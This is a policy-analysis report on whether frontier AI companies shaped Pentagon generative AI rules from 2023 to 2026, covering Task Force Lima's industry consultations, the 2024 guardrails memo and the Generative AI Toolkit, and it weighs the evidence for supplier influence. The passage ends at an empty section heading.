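# Frontier AI developers' influence on Pentagon generative AI policy, 2023 to 2026

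## How the Pentagon makes generative AI policy, and what counts as supplier influence

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code in response to instructions. The US Department of Defense began a concerted effort to write rules for it in August 2023. Since then, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, usually called frontier developers, have both advised the department and sold to it. In July 2025 four of them, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed agreements worth up to $200 million each to build prototypes for the armed forces. The department has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, and this report refers to it as "the Pentagon" throughout.

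Taking advice from AI suppliers may leave the Pentagon with rules that suit the suppliers. It may also improve the rules, since the suppliers know a good deal about how their models fail. In both cases, a claim of influence needs evidence that the advice changed the text. It also matters which part changed, because a developer could persuade the Pentagon to buy AI faster but fail to persuade it to forbid some military use, or the reverse.

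### Who writes the rules

The president can direct the Pentagon by executive order or memorandum, and Congress can do so by statute. The secretary and deputy secretary set policy for the whole department. The "principal staff assistants", senior officials below them such as the under secretaries and the chief information officer, set policy within their own fields. The military services and defense agencies carry out these policies and write their own procedures and training under them.

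The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) wrote most of the generative AI guidance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), the deputy secretary ordered its creation in December 2021, and it grew out of a joint AI center that the Pentagon had set up in 2018 to meet a requirement from Congress. The DoD Inspector General found that in June 2024 the office's charter and the department's main AI instruction were both still drafts, more than two years after the deputy secretary had asked for an AI policy. The CDAO therefore did much of its early consulting with industry on generative AI without a charter.

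The CDAO's charter, the Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), was issued in November 2024. Under it, the CDAO leads policy on AI assurance, the work of showing that a system is safe and reliable enough to use, and is also the principal officer for speeding up AI adoption. The office must also engage with industry and advise on keeping the industrial base healthy. Contact with suppliers is therefore part of its duties, and a meeting with one is unremarkable.

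In August 2025 the deputy secretary moved the CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service called this "an effective demotion", while supporters argued that it joined AI research to deployment. The change may also affect who can sign AI policy. The 2024 charter let the CDAO set policy in its own right, but *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), the Department of War's rulebook for its policy documents, omits the CDAO from its list of principal staff assistants, which includes the under secretaries.

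Other offices write AI rules too. The chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed procedures for AI-assisted software development in August 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Two months later, the Pentagon's contracting policy chief sent acquisition leaders a memo on buying AI that supports President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Through that memo, a White House demand reached contract officers, and supplier influence is not needed to explain it.

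The people behind a given text are often hard to identify. By late November 2026, the Pentagon had renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, and its website listed only two officials (Vincent 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). The Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions by February 2026 (Oliverio 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). An office that short of staff has reason to rely on outside expertise, but the vacancies alone are not evidence that it did.

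### How binding each document is

Pentagon documents on AI range from orders to advice, and journalists tend to call all of them "policy". The table lists the kinds that matter most for generative AI.

| Document | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential memorandum | The president | Directs the Pentagon, whose offices must give priority to turning it into standing policy |
| Directive | Secretary or deputy secretary | Standing policy for the whole department |
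| Instruction | A principal staff assistant | Standing policy within that official's field |
| Strategy or policy memo | Secretary or deputy secretary | Can set policy without the usual drafting process |
| Guidance memo | An office such as the CDAO | Depends on the signer's authority and the wording; often advice |
| Toolkit | Usually the CDAO | Voluntary help for program staff |
| Contract clause | The Pentagon and a supplier | Binds those two parties, under that contract |

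The Department of War rulebook allows 160 working days for a new directive or instruction after the first draft, or 192 with an optional extra legal review. Other offices comment, lawyers check the text, and the Pentagon publishes it on a central website. Urgent matters can go in a shorter form, the directive-type memorandum, which lapses after two years unless someone extends or replaces it. A memo from the secretary can skip this whole process. AI companies release new models every few months, which probably helps explain why so much AI policy has come out as memos.

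The secretary's policy memos are quicker to issue than directives and instructions, but influence on them is harder to trace. The public cannot read the memos on the central website, and an office needs separate approval to release one. The process for directives and instructions is not fully open either. The rulebook lets the official drafting one consult "external stakeholders" informally before the formal comment period. Its glossary does not define the phrase, which could mean other Pentagon offices, companies, or both.

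Guidance memos and toolkits have less authority than formal policy. Under the charter, the CDAO can set department-wide policy through instructions, directive-type memorandums and published federal rules. A guidance memo in any other form does not carry that authority by itself, although an official with power over a program can still order staff to follow it. The CDAO's *Responsible AI* web page describes its toolkits as "resources". A developer whose wording appeared in a toolkit would have shaped what program managers read, which is less influence than shaping what they must do.

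The directives and instructions higher in the table tell Pentagon personnel how to act. A supplier's obligations come mainly from its contract, as do any limits on use that it has persuaded the Pentagon to accept. Even a strict clause may cover only one supplier, and the next amendment can remove it.

### The rules that came before generative AI

The Pentagon already had AI rules when it began asking companies about generative models, and any later text that repeats them is weak evidence of supplier influence. The oldest of these with general reach are the five ethical principles of February 2020, set out in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*:

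- Responsible: staff exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for how AI is developed and used.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- Traceable: relevant staff understand the technology, with data sources, methods and documentation that they can audit.
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and undergoes testing for those uses throughout its life.
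- Governable: people can detect unintended behavior and disengage or deactivate a system that shows it.

These apply to combat and office work alike. The fourth is hard to apply to generative AI because a general-purpose model has no single well-defined use. A testing rule would therefore add something only if it specified how to test such a model.

The principles were partly a product of industry advice. They came from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers then chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, after 15 months of consultation that included commercial AI experts. A 2024 memo that repeats the principles may therefore reflect some of that earlier industry influence, but we can't infer from it what a developer obtained in 2024.

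The other main part of the baseline is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), whose revised version took effect on January 25, 2023. The directive counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. Its central standard is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike.

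Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, that testing is realistic, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

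Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt from this review. So are supervised systems that shoot down incoming attacks on a base or a crewed ship, supervised systems that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles against materiel targets, and some non-lethal systems. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in urgent cases.

The directive requires rigorous testing against adversaries who adapt, and new testing when the system changes after its first operational trials. A working group supports the senior reviewers. Only federal employees and active-duty service members may belong to it, so a developer might supply evidence for a review but cannot be a member.

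Human Rights Watch (2023) called the 2023 revision of the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks, and found that it did not radically change the November 2012 policy. This continuity helps in tracing supplier influence because much of the directive's approach predates large language models. The definitions remain contested, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating them.

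The directive also leaves a large gap. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. A language model that summarizes intelligence reports is therefore outside it. A model that ranks possible targets for an officer is a harder case, since the directive counts cueing and prioritizing targets as semi-autonomous functions when they are part of a weapon system. Much of what the military might do with generative AI had no specific use limit in 2023 beyond the law and the general principles. (By a use limit is meant a rule that forbids or restricts a purpose, as opposed to a safeguard, such as testing or human review, that makes a permitted use less risky.)

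### What the developers' own policies allowed

Developers publish rules about how customers may use their models, and these changed while the Pentagon was writing its guidance. OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. In 2025, Google dropped its pledge against AI for weapons and some kinds of surveillance. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* recounts both reversals. Anthropic instead announced in 2024 that it could write exceptions to its usage policy into contracts with selected government agencies, for instance to permit foreign intelligence analysis.

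All three changes allowed government work that the earlier rules had blocked or left in doubt. They make influence harder to identify, because a company whose policy matches a Pentagon text may have adjusted to its customer. The dates of the two texts, and of any earlier drafts, can help show who adjusted to whom.

### Four tests for a claim of influence

Access is the weakest evidence of influence. It means that the developer had a way to reach the people drafting the text while they could still change it. Some access is easy to show. In the July 2025 agreements, the companies committed to giving feedback on the Pentagon's strategies for adopting frontier AI, and Google's agreement has it "inform" CDAO strategy, as The Intercept reported from contract records. These terms show that the companies had a channel for advice, but not what advice, if any, they gave or whether anyone at the Pentagon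 took it.

A developer's request is stronger evidence of influence if it sought the provision, or something close to it, before the Pentagon adopted it. A dated letter can show this, as can a reply to a request for information (a public notice in which an agency seeks ideas without offering a contract). A blog post praising the rule after its publication does not show that the developer had asked for it.

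The policy text must also match the supplier's request in some distinctive way. Shared words such as "responsible" or "human oversight" are weak evidence of influence. The same unusual threshold, odd definition or sequence of steps is better evidence, provided the older rules don't contain it.

The last test is attribution, either by someone in a position to know, such as an official who drafted the text, or through an internal record showing where a change came from. Companies have reasons to claim credit and officials have reasons to deny that a company influenced them, so a statement from either is more credible when documents support it. A claim that passes all four tests is about as well traced as public evidence allows. If it passes only the first three, influence is plausible but unproven.

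Even a provision that passes the first three tests may have a source other than a supplier, most commonly existing policy. The Pentagon also borrows from elsewhere in government. CDAO's *Statement on DoD’s Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* describes the office's work on department-wide guidance to carry out risk practices from a White House budget office memo and a 2024 national security memorandum. A White House working group co-chaired by the CDAO was, in turn, adapting the Pentagon's responsible AI toolkit for other agencies. Congress can also require a rule, or press for one through hearings and reports. Finally, people who work on the same technical problem often reach the same answer independently. Most engineers, for example, would want to test a model before deploying it.

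In an invented example, a Pentagon guidance memo says, "Components will test each generative AI model before use, keep the means to shut it off, and test it again within 30 days of any supplier update." A developer then announces that this clause was its idea.

Most of the clause can't be credited to the developer because earlier policy already covered it. Testing and the means to shut a system off come from the 2020 principles, and Directive 3000.09 already requires new tests after changes to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Only the 30-day deadline and its extension to every generative model could show supplier influence. If the developer had asked for exactly that in a reply to the CDAO six months earlier, the claim of influence would meet the criteria of access, prior request and matching text, but only for that part of the clause.

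Another explanation could still defeat the claim that the developer influenced the deadline. A White House memo might have set the same deadline the year before. Five companies and a university might all have proposed 30 days, in which case the deadline can't be attributed to any single developer, though outside advice in general may have mattered. An email in which the drafter wrote that the deadline came from the developer's reply would settle most of the doubt. If the developer had asked for 90 days, or for no repeat testing at all, the clause would be evidence that the Pentagon had rejected its request.

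Whether a developer influenced a provision is separate from whether the provision is still in force. If a new secretary had withdrawn the memo a year later, the developer would have influenced Pentagon policy for that year, but the safeguard would no longer be in force. The CDAO's own charter has a smaller version of this problem, because it assigns the office duties under Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, two months after the charter took effect.

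## Task Force Lima's consultations with industry, 2023 to 2024

Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks set up Task Force Lima within the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) on August 10, 2023, to find out where the Pentagon could use generative AI and how to limit the risks. The task force gave AI companies an organized way to advise the Pentagon before most of the rules for the technology were written.

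Hicks set five objectives in her founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023):

- Accelerate promising generative AI projects and joint solutions.
- Bring scattered research and development into one community of practice.
- Evaluate solutions across doctrine, training, equipment, personnel, policy and similar areas.
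- Educate the workforce and build a culture of responsible use.
- Coordinate the department's dealings with other agencies, foreign partners, universities, civil society and industry.

The task force was therefore responsible for consulting industry but not for making policy, so persuading it did not by itself change any rule. Hicks asked it for recommendations that "relevant policy-making bodies" would then address. Navy Captain Xavier Lugo, who commanded it, planned for his team to first learn what people in the department wanted from generative AI, then support the more promising experiments, and finally compile its products for the CDAO Council, which would decide what became policy. DefenseScoop's *Inside Task Force Lima's exploration of 180-plus generative AI use cases* reported that the task force had no authority to publish guidance officially.

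Task Force Lima had a small core team of about 15 people and up to 18 months to finish its work, so it had a practical reason to use information from companies.

### The channels to industry

The CDAO published a request for information on September 6, 2023, and accepted responses until October 9. MeriTalk quoted several of the questions, including whether a company had a framework for classifying large language models' vulnerabilities and the threats to them. Others were about new ways to assure the accuracy, privacy and robustness of pre-trained models, and to reduce computing cost and time. ExecutiveGov's *CDAO Solicits Information on Generative AI* listed further questions about protecting users from these threats and fitting model output into work that needs human judgment. Neither account includes a question about which military uses the Pentagon should forbid. A company could have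 volunteered a view on that, but the CDAO was mainly asking for technical help.

The CDAO did not pay companies to reply, but they had a commercial reason to do so, because Lugo told DefenseScoop that a formal solicitation would follow once his team compiled the answers.

On September 27 the task force held an Industry Challenge Day, and more than 220 people from companies and universities registered. Lugo presented gaps in the technology that limited its military use, such as hallucination, the tendency of a language model to make up false information. He wanted ideas for measuring hallucination and guarding against it through changes to the model, the surrounding system or the way people worked. The task force also invited white papers and hoped eventually to work with the companies through Tradewinds, the CDAO's program for finding and buying AI products, according to DefenseScoop's *Task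 Force Lima chief gives first look at DOD’s vision* (2023).

The number of submissions is unclear. Lugo spoke of more than 120 responses to the RFI. CDAO's *Task Force Lima 101* (2023), a slide deck for a supplier forum on November 30, lists 103 white papers beside the RFI. The two figures may be counts of different things.

At the November forum, the CDAO asked companies to propose a "maturity model", a scale for judging whether a language model is good enough for a class of tasks such as summarizing or analyzing documents. Lugo compared the idea to the levels used for self-driving cars, where a car may be ready for some roads and not others. Companies had until December 7 to respond, and the CDAO promised to showcase the best ideas at its symposium in February 2024. Ashley Gray of Parsons, a defense contractor rather than a frontier developer, gave the talk on maturity models in the symposium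 collection that the CDAO (2024) posted.

This is about as close as the public record comes to a company contribution that someone could trace. The CDAO asked for a particular instrument, and a supplier then presented on that subject at the CDAO's own event. But the public summary of the task force's final report contains no maturity model, so there is no policy text to compare with the Parsons talk. (The CDAO issued another RFI, on testing, in June 2024.)

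### Which frontier developers took part

By the end of November 2023, the task force had 266 industry contacts at 122 companies. The CDAO slides do not list them. Lugo said the companies at Challenge Day were "not just the normal names", which suggests that some well-known AI companies came. He also stressed the number of firms that integrate other companies' models. No list of attendees appears to be public. None of the RFI responses appears to have been published by the CDAO or a respondent, or released under the Freedom of Information Act.

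OpenAI still banned military uses of its models in 2023. News of its software projects for the Pentagon emerged a week after it lifted the ban in January 2024, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024). The Pentagon work it had announced in 2023 ran through a different office, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which organized the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition to produce cybersecurity tools (Stars and Stripes, 2024). OpenAI could have dealt with the task force without breaking the ban, since answering an RFI is not a military use of a model.

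The evidence of access is better for 2024. The speaker list for the February symposium, posted by the events site Qwoted, included OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight. The Washington Times (2024) reported that representatives of Amazon and Microsoft were due to join panels on the task force's work. Later that year the chipmaker Nvidia shared a panel with Pentagon officials on how to acquire and scale computing power. Nvidia's *Generative AI in the Public Sector* billed the panel as including the task force's perspective. Nothing in the task force's slides or Lugo's interviews with DefenseScoop mentions Anthropic, Google or xAI attending a task force event.

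Lugo gave the fullest account of these contacts in a March 2024 talk, recorded in CSIS's *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* (2024). He said the Pentagon was only a week or two behind the state of the technology because industry was "so forthcoming". By his account, companies described what they were about to release and asked whether the department had a use for it. He added, "Not that we're shaping", apparently referring to the companies' products. He did not mention any company requesting a safeguard or a use limit.

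His one promise about use came at the February symposium, where he said that the Pentagon would not use a company's model if the company objected, according to *Here's how the military might use AI LLMs like ChatGPT*. That would let a developer keep its model out of the military altogether, but would not by itself let it sell the model and forbid particular missions. The remark, made on stage, was not binding, and the summary of the final report does not repeat it.

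### Where the interim guidance came from

The task force's first product was interim guidance on generative AI for the whole department. The Pentagon did not release it, but a CDAO spokesperson described four of its points to DefenseScoop, which published them in *New interim DOD guidance ‘delves into the risks’ of generative AI*:

- Components should document the risks of each use, justify the ones they accept and plan to reduce the others. The guidance did not impose outright bans on the tools.
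- Staff must not enter classified or controlled information into public tools, and anything they do enter must already have approval for public release.
- Staff are accountable for decisions they make with the tools' help, and should check all outputs.
- Staff should label documents that they produced with AI assistance (the guidance encouraged this but did not require it).

While the text was still in preparation, Lugo said his team had combined existing guidance from the military services and federal agencies and added what it had learned so far. The CDAO spokesperson also tied the text to the department's AI ethical principles and to earlier memos.

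The guidance's contents fit that account. The ban on entering controlled information restates existing rules, and personal accountability is the first of the 2020 principles. Lugo later told the CSIS audience that the guidance's two main messages were that current policies still applied and that a human was always accountable.

Suppliers would have welcomed the decision not to ban the tools, but Lugo had his own reason for it: the department needed to experiment to learn the tools' limits. He also saw a use for public models in low-stakes work such as first drafts. The services could be stricter, and the Space Force temporarily stopped its staff from using web-based tools such as ChatGPT. Lugo said he had known beforehand and saw no reason to object.

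The timing also makes supplier influence less likely but does not rule it out. Lugo recalled that his team produced the guidance within 30 days of the task force's creation, which would have been about a month before the RFI closed. But in the interview published on Challenge Day, he said the guidance was still to come. An early reply to the RFI could have reached the drafters, though no public evidence indicates that one did.

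### The final report and its public summary

The task force finished ahead of its deadline. In July 2024 Radha Plumb, who by then led the CDAO, said its report was nearly complete and due in August (DiNardo, 2024, *Task Force Lima report on generative AI nears 'final stages'*). The Pentagon then said little until late October, when it told DefenseScoop that the CDAO was reviewing the findings to align them with President Biden's new national security memorandum on AI (DefenseScoop, 2024, *Questions on DOD’s plans for generative AI swirl*). On December 11 Plumb closed the task force and released only an executive summary.

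CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* opens by tying the report to the October memorandum, so someone wrote or revised at least that passage after the task force had finished its work. The public text is therefore not exactly what Lugo's team wrote in August.

Much of the summary would suit companies that sell AI. The table lists the recommendations that suit them best, each with an explanation of why it might have been made even if no supplier had asked for it.

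| Recommendation | Who stood to gain | Another likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional security approval for language model services on the main cloud platforms | Cloud companies and the developers whose models they host | Military users wanted current models on protected networks |
| Make sure that the department can license frontier models | Frontier developers | Lugo had publicly challenged industry to make its newest models available inside the Pentagon |
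| Quicker security approvals that hold across the department | All software suppliers, especially new ones | The Pentagon was already trying to streamline these approvals |
| More computing power, with early notice of future demand | Cloud companies and chipmakers | Even the most advanced pilot projects were short of it |
| Rely on commercial models, and keep in-house research for the gaps | Frontier developers and integrators | Lugo put the cost of building a model at about half a billion dollars |

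No public document records a supplier asking for any of these recommendations, so every row fails the test of a prior request, though it would be surprising if no supplier had asked. The recommendations contain no number, deadline or unusual definition that could be matched to a company's submission, and no official has credited a company with any of them. The only remaining evidence is that companies had access, and most of the 122 companies are unnamed.

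The public request that accompanies the licensing recommendation came from the Pentagon and was addressed to the companies. Officials wanted the models at least as much as developers wanted the Pentagon as a customer. In his March 2024 talk, Lugo described the open internet as the "wild" and the Pentagon's own systems as a "zoo" with "cages" inside it. The newest models were in the wild, and he had asked industry how to bring them into the Pentagon's systems without letting them become outdated.

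The Pentagon's view on commercial models did change during the consultations. In September 2023 Lugo said that the department had not decided whether to build its own models. In February 2024 Craig Martell, Plumb's predecessor, told the symposium that paying industry to build them was better and more efficient (The Washington Times, 2024). By March Lugo regarded the matter as settled. He said that the handful of companies already building foundation models should continue to do so, though he left room for smaller models built for one purpose. Lugo's reason was the cost of building foundation models and constantly updating them. That is reason enough for the decision, although it was worth a lot of money to industry and companies were briefing his team throughout.

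Some of the CDAO's recommendations went against the interests of the largest suppliers, and frontier developers had little obvious reason to ask for them. The CDAO called for faster expansion of NIPRGPT and CamoGPT, two chatbots on secured Pentagon systems, to give staff an alternative to less secure commercial services. It also recommended working with universities and industry on affordable security solutions for start-ups and smaller vendors.

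The summary cautions about hallucinations, the difficulty of explaining a model's output, security weaknesses and limited testing methods. It advises leaders to "only deploy GenAI in situations for which it is well suited", and users to understand its limits before relying on it where safety or security is at stake. The CDAO also recommended placing test teams inside the pilot projects and writing plain-language guidance for users.

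These worries came from inside the Pentagon, where officials held them before industry had answered any questions. Martell said on August 7, 2023, three days before Hicks signed her memo, that the technology was not ready as a product. Lugo raised the problem of hallucination at the Challenge Day. That autumn Hicks told reporters that most commercial language model systems were not yet mature enough to comply with the department's ethical principles. Developers may still have supplied technical detail.

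The cautions are also less specific than the questions in the RFI. The CDAO had asked companies for threat frameworks and assurance methods, but the summary adopts no named framework, sets no passing score for any test and prohibits no military use. It leaves the guidelines and guardrails for later work, and the CDAO's 2024 guardrails memo covers part of that work.

Without the full report, outsiders can't tell whether the task force never wrote the missing detail or the CDAO left it out of the summary. Plumb called the report "detailed", according to AFCEA's *DoD Folds Task Force Lima Into a More Permanent AI Cell*. It may cite replies to the RFI, name the companies that sent them and give reasons for each recommendation. It may also contain the "acceptability criteria" that Lugo's team was supposed to develop to set how well a model must perform before the military used it for a given task.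 If the team proposed any limits on use, the public can't know whether a developer suggested them or who removed them. In July 2026 the CDAO's web page *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* still offered only the summary, and no copy of the full report appears to have been released under freedom of information law.

### The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell

On the day she closed the task force, Plumb launched the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell to carry out its recommendations. The CDAO ran it with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's outreach office for commercial technology. It started with $100 million, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon launches new generative AI ‘cell’ with $100M for pilots, experiments* (2024) broke down as follows:

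- $40 million in grants to small and non-traditional companies
- $35 million for four pilot projects with frontier models, two of them in support of front-line operations
- $20 million for "sandboxes", protected computing environments for developing and testing AI tools
- $5 million for experiments with military users

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle were each to run a sandbox. Google was the only frontier developer among them, and it got the role because it was a cloud provider. All four already held places on the Pentagon's main cloud contract, which is enough to explain the choice without the task force's consultations.

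The cell's remit was broader than the "low-risk mission areas" that Lugo had emphasized in September 2023. Its 15 priority areas included weapons development and testing, uncrewed and autonomous systems, information operations and cyber operations, as well as office functions such as finance and human resources. The task force had arrived at these areas by sorting uses that Pentagon staff proposed. It had received close to 230 proposals by March 2024, from enlisted personnel as well as senior commands such as Strategic Command. Lugo estimated in Nextgov's *DOD’s generative AI task force looks for ‘blind spots’* that about 60 percent of them only needed a chatbot. The companies knew that his team was collecting such ideas and pitched products to match, but the list seems to reflect military demand.

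Plumb said at the launch that companies were making their models more reliable, but that the department "has to have its own reliability standards", which would vary by use. She expected the standards to come out of the pilots, further testing and a new version of the responsible AI toolkit for generative models, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon sunsets generative AI task force, launches rapid capabilities cell*.

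## The 2024 guardrails memo and the Generative AI Toolkit

The new version of the responsible AI toolkit came out on December 11, 2024, the same day Plumb closed Task Force Lima. It is a free public guide for staff on the risks of a generative AI project, from the first proposal to daily use. The CDAO wrote it to implement a guardrails memo that it had issued five months earlier and does not appear to have published. If the companies' advice to the task force changed any safeguard, these two documents are among the most likely places for the change to appear.

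### What the memo covered

When the Pentagon issued its interim guidance in late 2023, a CDAO spokesperson told DefenseScoop that more detailed guidance was coming. A report on guidelines and guardrails followed in April 2024, and the memo on July 12. Neither text seems to be public, so it is unclear how much of the report went into the memo.

The memo's date and full title, *DoD Guidelines and Guardrails to Inform Governance of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, appear in the U.S. Marine Corps' *United States Marine Corps Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The toolkit's footnotes give a partial outline of the contents, because they cite sections of the memo on these subjects:

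- Data compliance: whether a project may use its data and handles it as the rules require.
- Drift: the loss of performance when a model meets data or conditions unlike those it was built for.
- Adversarial robustness: how well a model holds up against people trying to trick or corrupt it.
- Data cards and model cards: short standard documents that describe a dataset or a model, including its intended uses and known limits.
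- Overdependence: users trusting a model's output more than they should.
- Responsibility flows: who answers for each part of a system, and who takes over when something goes wrong.

All of these are safeguards rather than use limits. But the footnotes may not cover the whole memo, so the memo could contain a use limit they don't mention.

The Marine Corps guidance also lists the types of model the memo covers, including text-only and multimodal large language models, diffusion models and generative adversarial networks. These types are defined by how a model works, so the memo would cover a chatbot for drafting emails as well as one for planning strikes.

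The CDAO still had no final charter in July 2024, so the memo's force depended heavily on whether other offices used it. The Marine Corps did so that December, citing the memo as a basis for the duties of people who build or own generative AI systems. In July 2025, under a new administration, the U.S. Department of Defense went further, issuing a public affairs instruction that requires uses of AI in that field to comply with the memo.

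The Marine Corps rules may give some idea of what the memo said. Developers must record where training data came from before they build or fine-tune a model, and must test the system repeatedly, because the same input can produce different outputs. Users should "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use". The guidance discourages commands from banning the tools. But the Marine Corps drew on 41 references, and some of these rules resemble the 2023 interim guidance, so we can't be confident that any particular rule came from the memo.

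Nearly all of the 41 references are federal laws, orders, strategies and standards, and none lists a company as its author. The possible exception is a document on securing large language models, which the Marine Corps credits to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards. The file name includes a person's name, so NIST may only have hosted the document. Outside advice could easily enter military guidance under an agency's name in this way.

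Companies had access to the CDAO in time to influence the memo, since its request for information closed in October 2023, six months before the April report. The evidence doesn't meet the other three tests, because neither the replies nor the memo is public and no official has credited a company with any part of the memo. The memo's known subjects don't suggest a supplier's influence either. Auditable documentation and personal responsibility come from the 2020 ethical principles, and drift and adversarial attacks were familiar problems in machine learning long before ChatGPT. NIST also published its own profile of generative AI risks in July 2024. A supplier could still have shaped details, such as how often to check for drift, but only the memo's text would show that.

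### A worked example: buying a document summarizer

The Generative AI Toolkit divides a project into seven stages, from intake to use. A team can begin at any stage, but CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, the guide to the web version of the general toolkit, recommends starting at the outset and returning throughout. It also advises small teams to work through all the steps and roles.

The unit would first ask whether it needs generative AI at all. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), the announcement of the toolkit, highlights a prescreening guide for this purpose. The toolkit has users judge whether generative AI is suitable, feasible and advisable. For the logistics unit, this might go as follows:

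- Suitability: a summary is fine if officers only need the gist of a report. It is a poor fit if one omitted line about a cracked part could put an aircraft at risk, and a keyword search might do that job better.
- Feasibility: the unit needs an approved network, enough computing power and people who can run the system.
- Advisability: even if the model would work, the time saved may not justify the errors it would introduce.

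This is the step at which a sale is most likely to fall through, and suppliers had no obvious reason to ask for it.

Some questions in the assessment are labeled "gate", and users of the web version can choose to see only these, which the CDAO calls "the most critical items". A gate is meant to be a mandatory checkpoint, but the CDAO describes the whole toolkit as "a voluntary process". The logistics unit therefore has to clear the gates only if someone with authority over it says so. Even the Marine Corps, which holds commands responsible for using suitable risk frameworks, lists the toolkit alongside frameworks from NIST and the Defense Innovation Unit.

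If the unit goes ahead, it has to rely on the vendor for much of what it knows about the model. The toolkit therefore covers what to demand from vendors:

| Demand | What it could mean for the summarizer |
|---|---|
| Documentation | A model card stating what the model is for, what data went into it and where it does badly |
| Monitoring | Checks for drift after purchase, for instance when a new type of vehicle brings unfamiliar terms into the reports |
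| Security assessment | A check on whether text hidden in a report could make the model ignore its instructions |
| Red teaming | People deliberately attacking the system to find failures before an enemy does |

These demands are real burdens on a supplier, at least on paper, but the unit would have to write each one into the contract. If a vendor refused to describe its training data, the unit could buy elsewhere, go without the information or drop the project. A small unit would not have much leverage over one of the few frontier developers.

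Once the summarizer is running, the main danger is probably overreliance. After several months of good summaries, officers may stop opening the original reports. Under the Marine Corps rules, a user who accepts an output becomes responsible for it. The web version of the toolkit has a responsibility matrix for each item, so the unit can record in advance who checks the summaries and who can switch the system off.

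The web version of the toolkit does not store answers. A unit would save its own file or download a PDF, so the CDAO could not count completed assessments from the app alone. That makes it hard to tell how often anyone has used the toolkit, or whether a gate has ever stopped a purchase.

### Where the tools and practices came from

Much of the Generative AI Toolkit is older than the memo. The CDAO took the structure and much of the content from the Responsible AI Toolkit of November 2023, adding new or modified questions and 33 tools for risks specific to generative AI. The 2023 version came out about a month after replies to the task force's request for information were due, so the replies had little time to affect it. Any influence from the task force's consultations is more likely to be in the additions.

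For the older material, CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* credits three main sources: the guidelines and worksheets that the Defense Innovation Unit had written for its own AI projects, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and IEEE 7000, an engineering association's standard for addressing ethical concerns during system design.

The CDAO's slides, *DAGR SHIELD and the DoD RAI Toolkit*, explain how the office chose what to include. It worked from the top down to identify the classes of tools it would need to comply with the Constitution, executive orders, the ethical principles and similar commitments. It also worked from the bottom up, drawing on market research into existing commercial, government and open-source tools, as well as ethical frameworks and standards. Comparing the two showed where no suitable tool existed.

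Through this process, companies' products could get into the toolkit without any company asking. The contents page of the Generative AI Toolkit lists products from IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Google and Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Google is the only one of the four frontier developers with a product listed there, as the page includes none from OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

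A listing gives a company some visibility, but it does not show that the company advised the Pentagon on its rules. The CDAO can find an open-source tool online, read its documentation and add a link without speaking to the company that made it. The absence of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI does not show that they gave no advice, since a company can answer a request for information without having a testing tool to offer. xAI had also only launched in July 2023.

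A listed tool can still influence how staff carry out a safeguard. If a unit tests its summarizer with one company's software, that company's choice of measures and default settings will affect which failures the unit notices. This would happen even if the company had never heard of the toolkit. The influence is weak, since users can choose among the tools.

Model cards are the best example of a company practice that entered Pentagon guidance. Researchers mostly at Google proposed them in 2018, and Google researchers later developed the similar data cards. By 2024 model cards were common across the industry, and OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing comparable documents for their models. A Pentagon demand for such a document would therefore have meant little extra work for the frontier developers, though it might have been harder on a small vendor that had never written one.

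Google's researchers published the idea of model cards for anyone to use, years before the Pentagon wrote rules for generative AI. That origin does not make model cards a case of successful lobbying. No public record shows Google asking the CDAO to adopt them, and the CDAO could have learned of them from the research literature, another agency or its own market research.

Standards bodies are another indirect route. Companies comment on NIST's drafts, and their engineers help write IEEE standards. A developer's suggestion could have reached the toolkit that way and been credited to NIST or IEEE. To trace it, someone would have to compare the company's comments with successive drafts of the standard, and then the standard with the toolkit.

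### The toolkit's standing since 2024

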